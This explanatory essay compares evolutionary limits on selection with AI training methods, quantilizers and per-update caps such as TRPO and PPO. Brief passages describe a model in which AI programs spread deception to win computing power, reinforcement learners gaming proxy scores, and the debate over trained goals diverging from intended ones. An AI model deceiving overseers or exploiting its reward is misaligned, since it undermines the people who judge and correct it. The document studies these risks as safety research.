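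They estimate that a population with an effective size of 10,000 and selection of only 0.03 bits per draw could in theory gain 600 bits per generation, enough to specify the equivalent of 10 percent of the human genome in a million generations. They don't think this happened, because some selection was probably strong and because changes in its direction would have undone earlier gains. Still, for sexual species, the calculation removes the argument that weak selection on each gene could not have supplied enough information in the time available.

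### Keeping what selection has gained

The bound limits the gain in each generation but not the total gain over many generations. In real populations, mutation and drift also destroy information. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (Frank, 2012) describes an equilibrium in which selection adds exactly as much information in each generation as other forces remove. Any ceiling therefore depends on how much information a population can maintain.

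Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals, each with one copy of 1,000 genes. Each gene had a favourable and an unfavourable form, and each favourable form multiplied fitness by 1.01. Each offspring inherited a free mix of genes from two selected parents, and each gene mutated to its other form with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The population began with random genomes, each with about 500 genes in the favourable form. After 5,000 generations, the researchers recorded the population for 200,000 more.

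Selection maintained 88 bits of information about the number of favourable forms. Each gene accounted for only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to taking the favourable form about 67 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. A typical individual had about 670 favourable forms, almost 11 standard deviations more than a random genome. Without selection, the chance of an outcome worth 88 bits is about one in 3 × 10²⁶.

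The variance in relative fitness that maintained this difference was only 0.0017, so an individual's fitness typically differed from the average by about 4 percent. Selection on each gene was also weaker than drift, because the advantage of 0.01 is below 1/*N*, here 0.025. The unfavourable form of any single gene was often fixed for a time, but the trait stayed far from its neutral value because slight biases added up across many genes, as they did for the beetles' darkness.

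Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection can maintain up to about *N*/*μ* bits per unit of cost, where *μ* is the mutation rate per gene, as long as mutations are rare. Strong selection maintains only about 0.7/*μ*. The weak-selection formula gives about 74,000 bits per unit of cost for the simulated population, and the measured figure was 71,000.

In further simulations with 10,000 genes, stronger selection became wasteful because useful variants became more or less common depending on which other genes happened to accompany them. The population maintained less information than it would have if the genes had evolved independently, and extremely strong selection maintained less than moderate selection. Breeders face a similar problem, because very strict selection brings faster gains at first but uses up the genetic diversity that later gains require.

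### Copying errors and genome length

The best-known ceiling is the error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen described in 1971. Consider a genome of *L* letters, each of which has a probability *μ* of being miscopied. The chance that a copy has no errors is (1 − *μ*)ᴸ, or approximately *e*^(−*μL*). Suppose that one best sequence reproduces *σ* times as fast as all the others. It can maintain its numbers only if *σe*^(−*μL*) is greater than 1, which means that

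$$L < \frac{\ln\sigma}{\mu}$$

Above this length, the best sequence produces faulty copies faster than selection can remove them, and it is lost among the mutants. The limits below assume that the best sequence reproduces twice as fast as its rivals.

| Errors per letter copied | Longest genome that selection can maintain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 letters |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 letters |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million letters |

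The error rate in the top row is a rough guess for life before it had good copying enzymes. Many RNA viruses have an error rate close to the one in the middle row, and their genomes are typically around 10,000 letters long. The bottom row is close to the human rate.

In Eigen's model, weak selection lowers the ceiling. If the best sequence's advantage falls from twofold to 1 percent, ln *σ* falls from 0.69 to 0.01, and the longest genome at one error in 100 million shrinks from 69 million letters to one million. But the model resembles a phrase program that rewards only the complete sentence, because a sequence with one wrong letter is as unfit as any other imperfect sequence. If each letter affects fitness separately, selection only has to outweigh mutation at that letter, which means *s* must exceed *μ*. A 1 percent advantage is a million times larger than an error rate of one in 100 million.

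The human genome has about three billion letters, compared with the 69 million in the table. Most of them can probably change with little effect, but enough matter to cause difficulty. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, estimate that each copy of the human genome gains 1 to 10 new harmful mutations per generation. *E. coli* gains about one per 10,000 genome copies. If each mutation lowered fitness by 0.1 percent, about 90 percent of *E. coli* would carry no harmful mutations, but every human would carry some.

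Haldane proposed in 1937 that selection must remove every harmful mutation through a death or a failure to reproduce. Under the resulting formula, one new harmful mutation per genome copy would reduce average human fitness to 14 percent of that of a person with no harmful mutations, and ten would reduce it to about two billionths. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues regard such calculations as unrealistic for humans, partly because they ignore how much harm each mutation does. Like Haldane's speed limit, the formula also measures fitness against an individual who does not exist.

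Recombination raises the ceiling because it can bring several harmful mutations together in one offspring, so that a single death removes them all. An asexual lineage cannot separate a good gene from the harmful mutations elsewhere in the same genome. De Vladar and Barton give the maximum number of genes that selection can maintain as about 1/*μ* without sex and as many as 1/*μ*² with free recombination, where *μ* is the error rate. If *μ* is one in 100 million, the limits are 10⁸ genes without sex and 10¹⁶ with it. The limit with sex is so high that something else must limit the size of real sexual genomes.

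The computer scientist Chris Watkins derived a related limit for organisms without recombination. As Hledík and colleagues report it, such organisms can maintain only about ln(*N*)/*μ* bits, however strong selection is. For a population of a million and an error rate of one in 100 million, the limit is about 1.4 billion bits. Most bacteria are far below it. The whole *E. coli* genome could hold at most about nine million bits, and its lower error rate raises the limit further. In his slides *Precision of adaptation*, Watkins adds that sexual populations can use their greater capacity only if their genetic codes are "distributed". This fits the result that many weakly selected genes store information with the least selection.

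### The drift barrier

Drift imposes a different ceiling, on how finely selection can tune a trait. Improvements usually shrink as a trait approaches its best value, until the next one's advantage is less than 1/*N*e and selection cannot favour it reliably. Most mutations that affect a trait make it worse, so the trait settles slightly short of that value. When researchers remove most selection by breeding each generation from one or a few randomly chosen individuals, these mutations accumulate, and growth rate and other measures of fitness slowly decline in many species.

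The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch, who developed the idea of the drift barrier, tested it on the accuracy of DNA copying. Nearly every organism would benefit from fewer harmful mutations, but species differ enormously in how accurately they copy their DNA. The following figures are rounded.

| Species | Mutations per DNA letter per generation | Effective population size |
|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium* (a single-celled pond organism) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁸ |
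| *E. coli* | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁸ |
| Fruit fly | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁶ |
| Human | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁴ |

The human mutation rate per generation is about 600 times that of *Paramecium*, partly because a human generation includes many cell divisions, but Lynch's theory predicts the overall trend. Suppose that a human variant prevents 1 percent of harmful mutations, or about 0.02 per birth, and that each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.1 percent. Recombination separates the variant from the mutations it has prevented within a couple of generations, so its advantage is only about 0.00004. That is less than 1/*N*e, which is 0.0001 for an effective population size of 10,000. Selection could not reliably spread this variant or remove one that made copying slightly worse.

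The data do not prove that drift is the cause. Biologists usually estimate effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate, so a low mutation rate tends to produce a large estimate automatically. The arithmetic also fits bacteria less well. Preventing 1 percent of the harmful mutations in *E. coli* would give an advantage of about one in a million, a hundred times larger than 1/*N*e, yet the bacteria have not evolved that improvement. More accurate copying may take more time or energy, or competition between linked mutations may make their populations drift more than expected from their size.

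### Weak relative to what?

Whether weak selection lowers a ceiling depends on what it has to outweigh.

| Limit | What it restricts | Effect of weaker selection |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane's cost | Rate of substitution | None on the cost per substitution |
| Information bound | Rate of gain | Slower gain, but more information per unit of cost |
| Error threshold | Genome length | Lower ceiling |
| No recombination, ln(*N*)/*μ* | Total information | Even unlimited selection cannot exceed it |
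| Drift barrier | Precision of a trait | Less precision once *s* is near 1/*N*e |

A 1 percent advantage is a hundred times the drift threshold in a population with an effective size of 10,000. The same advantage is too small for selection to act on reliably if the effective size is 50, and it cannot preserve a gene that mutates in 2 percent of births.

A population can gain information quickly even when selection on each gene is weak, if thousands of genes respond together. When the total variation in fitness is small, the population gains information slowly, but the information accumulates until mutation and drift remove it as fast as selection adds it.

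None of these ceilings would stop a reasonably large population from building an eye in 1 percent steps. They limit the length of genome that selection can maintain and how precisely it can perfect each part. A population can still stop improving far below these ceilings, because every route to a better design passes through worse ones, as with the backward retina, or because the necessary mutations never arise.

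## How far does an AI training loop work like selection over generations?

Training changes an AI system in small steps, each starting from the result of the last, much as each generation of beetles starts from the survivors of the one before. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which together determine how likely the model is to produce any given piece of text. Each training step alters the weights slightly. How closely this resembles natural selection depends on how the training method determines those changes.

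### One step of training

In gradient descent, a computer measures the model's error, or loss, on a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 5 the gradient is 4. With a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of the step) of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.4 to 4.6, and the next step takes it to 4.28. Because each batch is a random sample of the training data, its gradient differs somewhat from the gradient for all the data, a difference called batch noise.

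Language models first learn in this way during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and works from rewards. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, describe one step of a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer scores 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. A gradient step then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, subject to a clipping rule that limits each update. If all eight answers are right, their scores don't differ and nothing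 changes, just as selection on a variant stops once every beetle carries it.

| In evolution | In training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Selection coefficient | Learning rate times the difference in reward | Engineers can change it at any time |
| Genetic drift | Noise from random batches and answers | Drift can eliminate a variant, but noise only makes an answer rarer |
| Fitness differences | Differences in reward or loss | Bad answers also push the weights, away from themselves |
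| Inheritance | Weights kept for the next step | There is usually one set of weights and no population |

### Rewards as fitness

For reinforcement learning, the first row of the table can be exact. The replicator equation, the standard description of selection, multiplies each variant's share of the population by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. Now consider a very simple policy that stores a separate number for each possible answer and can change each number independently. One version of reinforcement learning, the natural policy gradient, measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. For this policy, it turns an answer's probability *p* into

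$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\eta r}}{\sum_b p_b\,e^{\eta r_b}}$$

where *r* is the answer's reward, *η* is the learning rate and the sum covers all possible answers. This is the replicator equation with a fitness of *e*^(*ηr*). If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and *η* is 0.01, each step multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.01. That is the dark beetle's advantage. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches 50 percent after about 1,380 steps.

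The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each adjustment by the answer's current probability. In the same example, its average update would take about 50 million steps to reach 50 percent, because the model learns only from answers it produces. If it writes eight answers per step, a one-in-a-million answer appears about once in 125,000 steps. Until it appears, training cannot reward it, just as selection cannot favour a mutation that has not occurred.

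In a real language model, the same weights produce every answer, so rewarding one answer also changes the probabilities of many others, including answers to questions outside the batch. Genes that affect several traits cause a similar complication in biology.

### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

A training method can reduce the loss without calculating a gradient. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a method that adds a small random number to every weight of a network, keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and otherwise restores the old weights. They proved that when the mutations are very small, the weights on average follow the same path as in a form of gradient descent.

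This is because a random mutation is equally likely to raise or lower the loss, and the rule rejects those that raise it. If *σ* is the typical change to one weight, the average step, counting rejected mutations as zero, is *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ* downhill. A looser rule accepts a harmful mutation with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*U*), where Δ*U* is the increase in loss and *β* sets how strict the rule is. This looser rule matches ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2, plus random noise.

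Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks with 90 and 7,489 weights, which they trained to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs scattered around the gradient-descent path, but the averages of 1,000 runs for the small network and 100 for the larger one came close to it. With larger mutations, the averages no longer matched the path. Even when they do match, mutation is much less efficient than gradient descent. In the larger network, a typical step moves the weights about 61*σ* in random directions for every 0.4*σ* downhill. As with the beetles, the small but consistent movement eventually outweighs the much larger random changes, which here takes roughly 23,500 steps.

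Arthur goes further and claims that ordinary gradient descent on random batches "is performing cumulative selection on the parameters". He argues that it meets his three conditions because the updates vary the weights at random, weights with a high loss change faster and so persist for less time, and a small learning rate keeps the variation below the error threshold.

The first of these is doubtful. Only the choice of batch is random, and the average update over many batches points downhill, whereas mutations in organisms have no such tendency. In the germinal centres that DeWitt and colleagues studied, harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. Gradient descent also doesn't test a noisy update and discard it if it fails. Whitelam and colleagues' comparison runs calculated the gradient from all 1,000 data points, with no randomness, and the networks still learned. Those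 runs don't meet Arthur's first condition for cumulative selection. Arthur acknowledges that his conditions are very general and that perhaps too many processes meet them.

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, makes the difference precise. In the form given by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it splits the change in a trait's average, *z̄*, into two parts:

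$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \text{average change from parent to offspring}$$

The first part of the Price equation is selection, the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, *f*/*f̄*. The second is change during transmission, such as mutation. When the trait is fitness itself, mutation usually makes the second part negative, and selection has to outweigh it for fitness to rise. A single network trained by gradient descent has no population, so the covariance is zero and all its improvement comes from the second part. Gradient descent is cumulative, because every step builds on the last, but it improves the network by directed change instead of selection. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, since the answers vary at random and the rewards determine which are reinforced, though a gradient still determines how the weights change.

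### Language models trained by mutation

Evolution strategies are training methods that mutate the weights themselves. In each step, the computer makes *N* copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then calculates the next model from all of them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *ε*ᵢ is the mutation in copy *i*, and *α* sets the step size. *Z*ᵢ is the copy's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the group average.

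In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made this work for models with billions of weights using only 30 copies per step, though researchers had long assumed it would not work at that size. They tested it on the Countdown task, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of their seven models. PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, is another reinforcement learning method.

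| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, evolution strategies added an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods for each model but used a single setting for evolution strategies, which, if anything, put their own method at a disadvantage.

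The advantage depends on the task and the measure. Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies on mathematics problems, using about the same amount of computation for each. GRPO produced larger average gains when a model had one attempt at a problem, and evolution strategies did better when one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts was enough. After training on the easier set of problems, GRPO models scored below the untrained model on both multiple-attempt measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on a few ways of answering, much as very strict breeding uses up genetic variation.

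Nobody has settled how large the population needs to be. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that researchers had believed evolution strategies needed thousands of copies. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) found that two copies could be enough on two sets of problems without standardizing the scores, though they don't claim that two are always enough.

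Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used far more copies, up to 1,048,576, to train a small language model from scratch. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size, but it needed about 180 times as much computing time. Sarkar and colleagues also trained an existing model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours, which raised its score on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 7 to 33 percent. On a harder competition, its score rose only from 11 to 13 percent. They proved that with small enough mutations, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, which extends the link that Whitelam and colleagues found for single networks.

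In evolution strategies, better mutants do not replace their parent, despite what the name suggests. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps. For most of the run, nearly all of the 30 mutants in each step scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving.

A mutant that scores below the group's average has a negative *Z*, so the update formula subtracts its mutation. Even the worst mutant therefore helps set the direction of the step, whereas a beetle that dies young leaves nothing to the next generation. The average of the *Zε* terms is the covariance between score and mutation, which corresponds to the selection part of the Price equation. Averaging 30 mutations also cancels much of their randomness, so the damage from mutation mostly disappears. With Dailey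 and colleagues' settings, the combined step is about 9 percent as long as a typical mutation. In their mathematical model, the harm from random movement grows with the square of the distance, so the step does less than 1 percent of the harm that a single mutation does. When they instead moved the parent a similarly small distance towards the best of the 30 mutants, it still improved, but more slowly.

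Most of the weights' movement is still useless. Dailey and colleagues estimate that each step moves the weights about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The useful movements add up while the random ones partly cancel, but after 500 steps the irrelevant movement would still be at least 680 times as large. Ba and colleagues found that the gains came from a small subset of the larger weight changes. This resembles Kimura's view of the genome, in which most replacements are neutral and a few account for adaptation.

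*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method closer to natural selection. The method trains several models at once, replaces some of them along the way and mutates their training settings. With eight models, the best score on a set of reasoning puzzles was 79.36 percent after up to 66 hours. With 16 it was 80.96 percent, and the larger population tried 363 combinations of settings instead of 205. Whole models replace one another in this method, but they can still learn by gradient descent between replacements.

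### What the differences change

Comparing the number of training steps with a number of generations tells us very little about how strongly training has optimized a system, because one step can do much more than one generation. Dailey and colleagues improved an existing language model at Sudoku in 500 updates, and Sarkar and colleagues used 618 on Countdown, while Nilsson and Pelger's estimate for the eye is 364,000 generations. But a step of gradient descent adjusts billions of weights at once, each in a direction calculated to help. Each step of Whitelam and colleagues' mutation rule uses at most one bit of information, which is whether to accept or reject a single mutation. The Sudoku run graded 30 copies on 800 problems in every step. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the grades could carry up to 24,000 bits, though most of that is surely redundant. In MacKay's example of sexual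 selection, a population of 1,000 gained about 40 bits per generation.

Evolution had to build the eye's optics from a flat patch of cells, but most reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model that can already write, calculate and reason to some extent. This is more like breeding maize from a varied stock, where selection can quickly make rare combinations common. The population sizes used in experiments fit this comparison, since 30 copies were enough to improve pretrained models, while training from scratch worked much better with very large populations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Still, if a pretrained model occasionally produces an unwanted behaviour, weak training may be enough to make it common.

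In populations without sexual reproduction, useful mutations in different individuals compete instead of combining. Training has no sexual reproduction either, but gradient descent avoids this problem because each update adds together the changes computed from all the examples in a batch. Evolution strategies combine the changes from their mutants in the same way. The limits biologists have calculated for asexual populations therefore do not apply to either method. They may be more relevant when whole models replace one another, because what the discarded model had learned can be lost.

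Engineers can also look ahead. They can save a copy of a model, test it, return to an earlier version or change the reward. They can accept a temporary loss of performance to reach a better design, which natural selection cannot do deliberately, so an obstacle like the one that keeps the vertebrate retina backward would not necessarily stop them. Foresight can make training safer if engineers notice and reverse a harmful trend. But when they train several models and keep the one that scores best, they add a round of selection that a limit on each training step does not cover.

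AI systems may increasingly take over this design work. Harris models AI programs that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each line of programs receives. Because programs design their successors deliberately, and a successor may look nothing like its parent, the model replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible programs. Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants perform, which can differ from how well the program itself performs, and average fitness need not rise. Average fitness does approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. In the model, deception spreads if deceiving people gets a program more computing power than its real usefulness justifies. Harris suggests that objective tests may reduce this risk better than human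 judgment. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any response by them to human behaviour, so it illustrates a risk without estimating how likely it is.

### Evolution as evidence about AI

The best-known argument from evolution to AI concerns goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Natural selection favoured human ancestors only for how many copies of their genes they passed on, yet people don't try to maximize those copies, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that a system trained hard on a precise objective may not pursue it, especially in circumstances unlike those of its training. His colleague Nate Soares added that human abilities work far outside the ancestral environment, while the link between human desires and genetic success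 did not hold up nearly as well. He expects that as AI systems become more capable, their abilities will similarly carry over to new circumstances better than their intended goals.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that this compares the wrong things. Evolution shaped adults' values indirectly, by shaping the brain's learning processes and reward circuits, and each person's values then developed through learning over a lifetime. On this view, training a network corresponds to a person's learning, and evolution is closer to the researchers who design the training method. Pope and Nora Belrose argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that engineers also have far more control than evolution did, because they choose the training data and can read and change every weight. They added that the brain's reward system reliably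 gives people empathy and parental feelings, which suggests that rewards can instil values fairly dependably.

Human evolution still shows, despite Pope's objection, that strong optimization for one thing can produce a mind that wants others. But this is a single case, and it is weak evidence of how often the same will happen in training, which changes a system by a very different method. Full access to the weights doesn't settle the matter either, because engineers can read the numbers without understanding what they do. The critics are right that gradient descent is more direct and precise than natural selection, which gives engineers a better chance of steering training. The same precision also makes it easier for small steps to add up to strong optimization.

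## If every training step is limited, is the total change limited?

A limit on each training step limits how fast a system changes. It limits the total change only if the steps are few or tend to cancel out. One proposal for mild optimization, the quantilizer, has an exact guarantee about harm, so we can calculate how much that guarantee weakens when a system makes many limited choices in a row.

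### Choosing from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. A quantilizer starts with a set of actions that people trust, such as the things a competent employee might do, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by a proxy score, then picks at random from the best fraction *q* of the set (the best tenth if *q* = 0.1) instead of taking the top-scoring action.

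Let *D*(*a*) be the trusted probability of an action and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Throwing away nine tenths of the probability and scaling up the rest makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely, so in general

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which the score may not measure at all. As long as harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

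$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what the trusted set would cause. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives limits of 10 times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the emails an office would normally send leaks a customer's records, and that these emails score well. A system that always sends the top-scoring email might leak records every time, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so at most once in 10,000 emails. This limit depends on the quantilizer choosing at random. A system that always sent the email ranked at the ninetieth percentile would seem just as moderate, but it would send one normally rare email every time, and that email might be a leak.

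Taylor's guarantee depends on the trusted set. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the benefits that the score leaves out. If ordinary actions have large unmeasured benefits and large unmeasured harms that usually cancel, a quantilizer may keep the harms without the benefits.

Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. Reinforcement learning systems exploited the score in all three. A car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which imitated only the human demonstrations with the best scores, did better than these systems on the real goal in all three tasks. They did much better than a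 system that imitated all the demonstrations on the hopping robot task, at *q* = 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page on an online forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### What happens when the choices form a chain

A system that acts in the world makes many choices, and the guarantee weakens quickly if each choice has its own limit. The probability of any particular series of *n* choices can rise by a factor of 1/*q* at every step, so the limit for the whole series is

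$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{n}$$

With *q* = 0.1 and *n* = 6, that is a million.

Suppose a safe has a six-digit code, and the trusted behaviour is to dial digits at random, which opens the safe one time in a million. If the score ranks the right digit highest at each position, the best tenth of the ten digits contains only the right one. A system that applies *q* = 0.1 to each digit therefore opens the safe every time, even though random dialling would pick each of those digits one time in ten. If the system instead applies *q* = 0.1 once, to complete codes, it picks at random from the best 100,000 codes and opens the safe at most once in 100,000 tries.

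The loss is this severe only when the harm comes from a combination of choices. If each choice does its own separate harm, as when a clerk sometimes misfiles a document, the expected harm from each choice rises at most tenfold, and so does the total. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system faces one choice after another.

Engineers could divide a fixed allowance among the steps. To keep the total increase below tenfold over six choices, each choice would need *q* = 0.68, which means discarding only the worst third of the options. Over 1,000 choices, each would need *q* = 0.9977, which means discarding about one option in 430. Limiting the total over a long series therefore leaves almost no room for optimization at each step, unless the system can save its allowance for the choices that matter.

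Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, developed a version for sequences of decisions that avoids the compounding. It compares the system's whole way of behaving with a fixed trusted one, using the share of time spent in each of a finite number of states. If the system's share for every state is at most ten times the trusted share, expected harm is at most ten times the trusted level, however many decisions the system makes. The calculation is practical in principle, because the computing time grows only as a power of the problem's size.

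Kosoy's result requires that the rules by which actions lead from one state to another are known, and that the harm is a sum of amounts assigned to individual states. The method works for the safe if each state records all the digits dialled so far, because "all six correct" is then a state that random dialling reaches one time in a million. If each state records only the latest digit, no state corresponds to an open safe, and the limit gives no protection.

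### Halving a pool 20 times

A series of mild choices can also lead outside the range of the original options. In a pool of 1,048,576 candidates whose scores follow a bell curve, discarding the worse half applies one bit of selection. After 20 halvings, only the best candidate is left, and its score is about 4.9 standard deviations above the original average.

Now suppose the pool has only 1,000 candidates, but the surviving 500 reproduce after each halving. Their offspring inherit their scores in full, and enough new variation arises around those scores to restore the original spread. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the average score rises by 0.8 standard deviations every round.

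| Rounds of halving | Fixed pool: average of the survivors | Fresh variation each round: average of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 16.0 |

The scores are in standard deviations of the original pool. Each halving of the fixed pool gains less than the one before, because selection can only pick from existing candidates and very few of them score far above average. With fresh variation, new candidates appear around the latest survivors, so the range of available scores rises with the average. After seven rounds, the average survivor scores higher than the best of the original million. After 20 rounds, the breeding program has tested only 20,000 candidates but reached a score of 16 standard deviations, which would occur in the original pool about once in 10⁵⁷ draws. That is about 190 bits of improbability from 20 rounds that each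 discarded half the candidates.

This is compatible with the proof by Hledík and colleagues that a population cannot gain more information than the total cost of selection, because their total includes a cost for every parent drawn and so can reach 1,000 bits per round here.

The difference between one step and the total is just as large in KL divergence. Shifting a bell curve by *m* standard deviations without changing its width gives a divergence of *m*²/2 nats. One round shifts the curve by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.32 nats, and 20 rounds shift it by 16, or 128 nats. The total is 400 times one step because the divergence from the start grows with the square of the number of steps when they all go the same way.

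The example assumes complete inheritance and a constant supply of variation, so it gives an upper bound. If offspring inherited 40 percent of the parents' advantage, the average would rise by 0.32 standard deviations per round and reach 6.4 after 20 rounds, still beyond the best of a million. The high-oil maize advanced at about that rate.

Picking the best of a million answers from a frozen model is like halving the fixed pool. Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding, because each new batch of answers comes from the updated model.

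### Limits on the size of each update

Many reinforcement learning methods already limit each step. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced one of the best known, usually called TRPO. A training program estimates which actions are better from data that the current policy produced, and these estimates become unreliable once the policy changes much. The researchers proved that the new policy's true performance is at least its estimated performance minus a penalty:

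$$\text{true performance} \ge \text{estimated performance} - C\,D_{\max}$$

*D*ₘₐₓ is the largest KL divergence between the old policy and the new one in any situation. If each update maximizes the right-hand side, performance never falls. But with a typical discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward count 1% less for each step it is delayed, *C* is 39,600 times the largest advantage that any action has over the policy's average. A penalty that large would make the steps tiny, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a cap of 0.01 on the average divergence per update.

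The cap makes optimization more reliable. With it, simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk from simple rewards. An older method that used the same kind of step, but with a fixed penalty instead of a cap, handled the two easier problems but did not learn to hop or walk forward. After each update, the new policy becomes the reference for the next, so no constraint keeps the policy close to the one that training began with. Schulman and colleagues trained a policy for 500 updates on each of seven Atari games.

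A cap of 0.01 nats can allow a large change within a few updates. Suppose a policy takes a certain action one time in a million. TRPO's measure weights each action by its old probability, so an action that almost never occurred barely counts, and a single update could raise its probability to about 1 percent without exceeding the cap. Ten more updates could take it past 50 percent. The cap would allow this, though training would rarely move that fast because the policy has to try an action before training can reward it.

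*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same kind of cap to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. It again measures divergence from the previous policy, but in the reverse direction, weighting by the new probabilities. With the same cap, the rare action could rise to at most about 0.16 percent after one update, which is a stricter limit but still allows a 1,600-fold increase.

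PPO, which Qiu and colleagues compared with evolution strategies, uses a simpler method. For each action in the data, it divides the new probability by the old one and ignores any gain in the objective once this ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. This clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further, but doesn't strictly limit it. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks. An update that improves other actions can push a clipped action's ratio further out, because the same weights control all the probabilities. Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones, can do the same. The conditions for a clipped ratio to move further out occurred in 25 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the task.

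Even if the ratio stays in range for every action in the data, the divergence is not bounded. Suppose a policy takes each of three actions a third of the time, and the data contain only the first. An update can leave the first action's probability unchanged while the second's falls to zero and the third's doubles. The first action's ratio is then 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new is infinite.

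Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, also found that PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit when training a simulated humanoid. They note that the ratios all equal 1 when a round of updates begins, so clipping doesn't affect the first step. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that clipping can leave no gradient to pull a policy back once it has moved too far. But when Engstrom and colleagues tuned the training well, the average divergence between successive policies stayed small. They traced much of PPO's behaviour to details of the software and the optimizer rather than the clipping rule.

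A version of PPO that enforced its range perfectly would not limit the total change. A probability that rises by a factor of 1.2 per update goes from one in a million to 50 percent in 72 updates.

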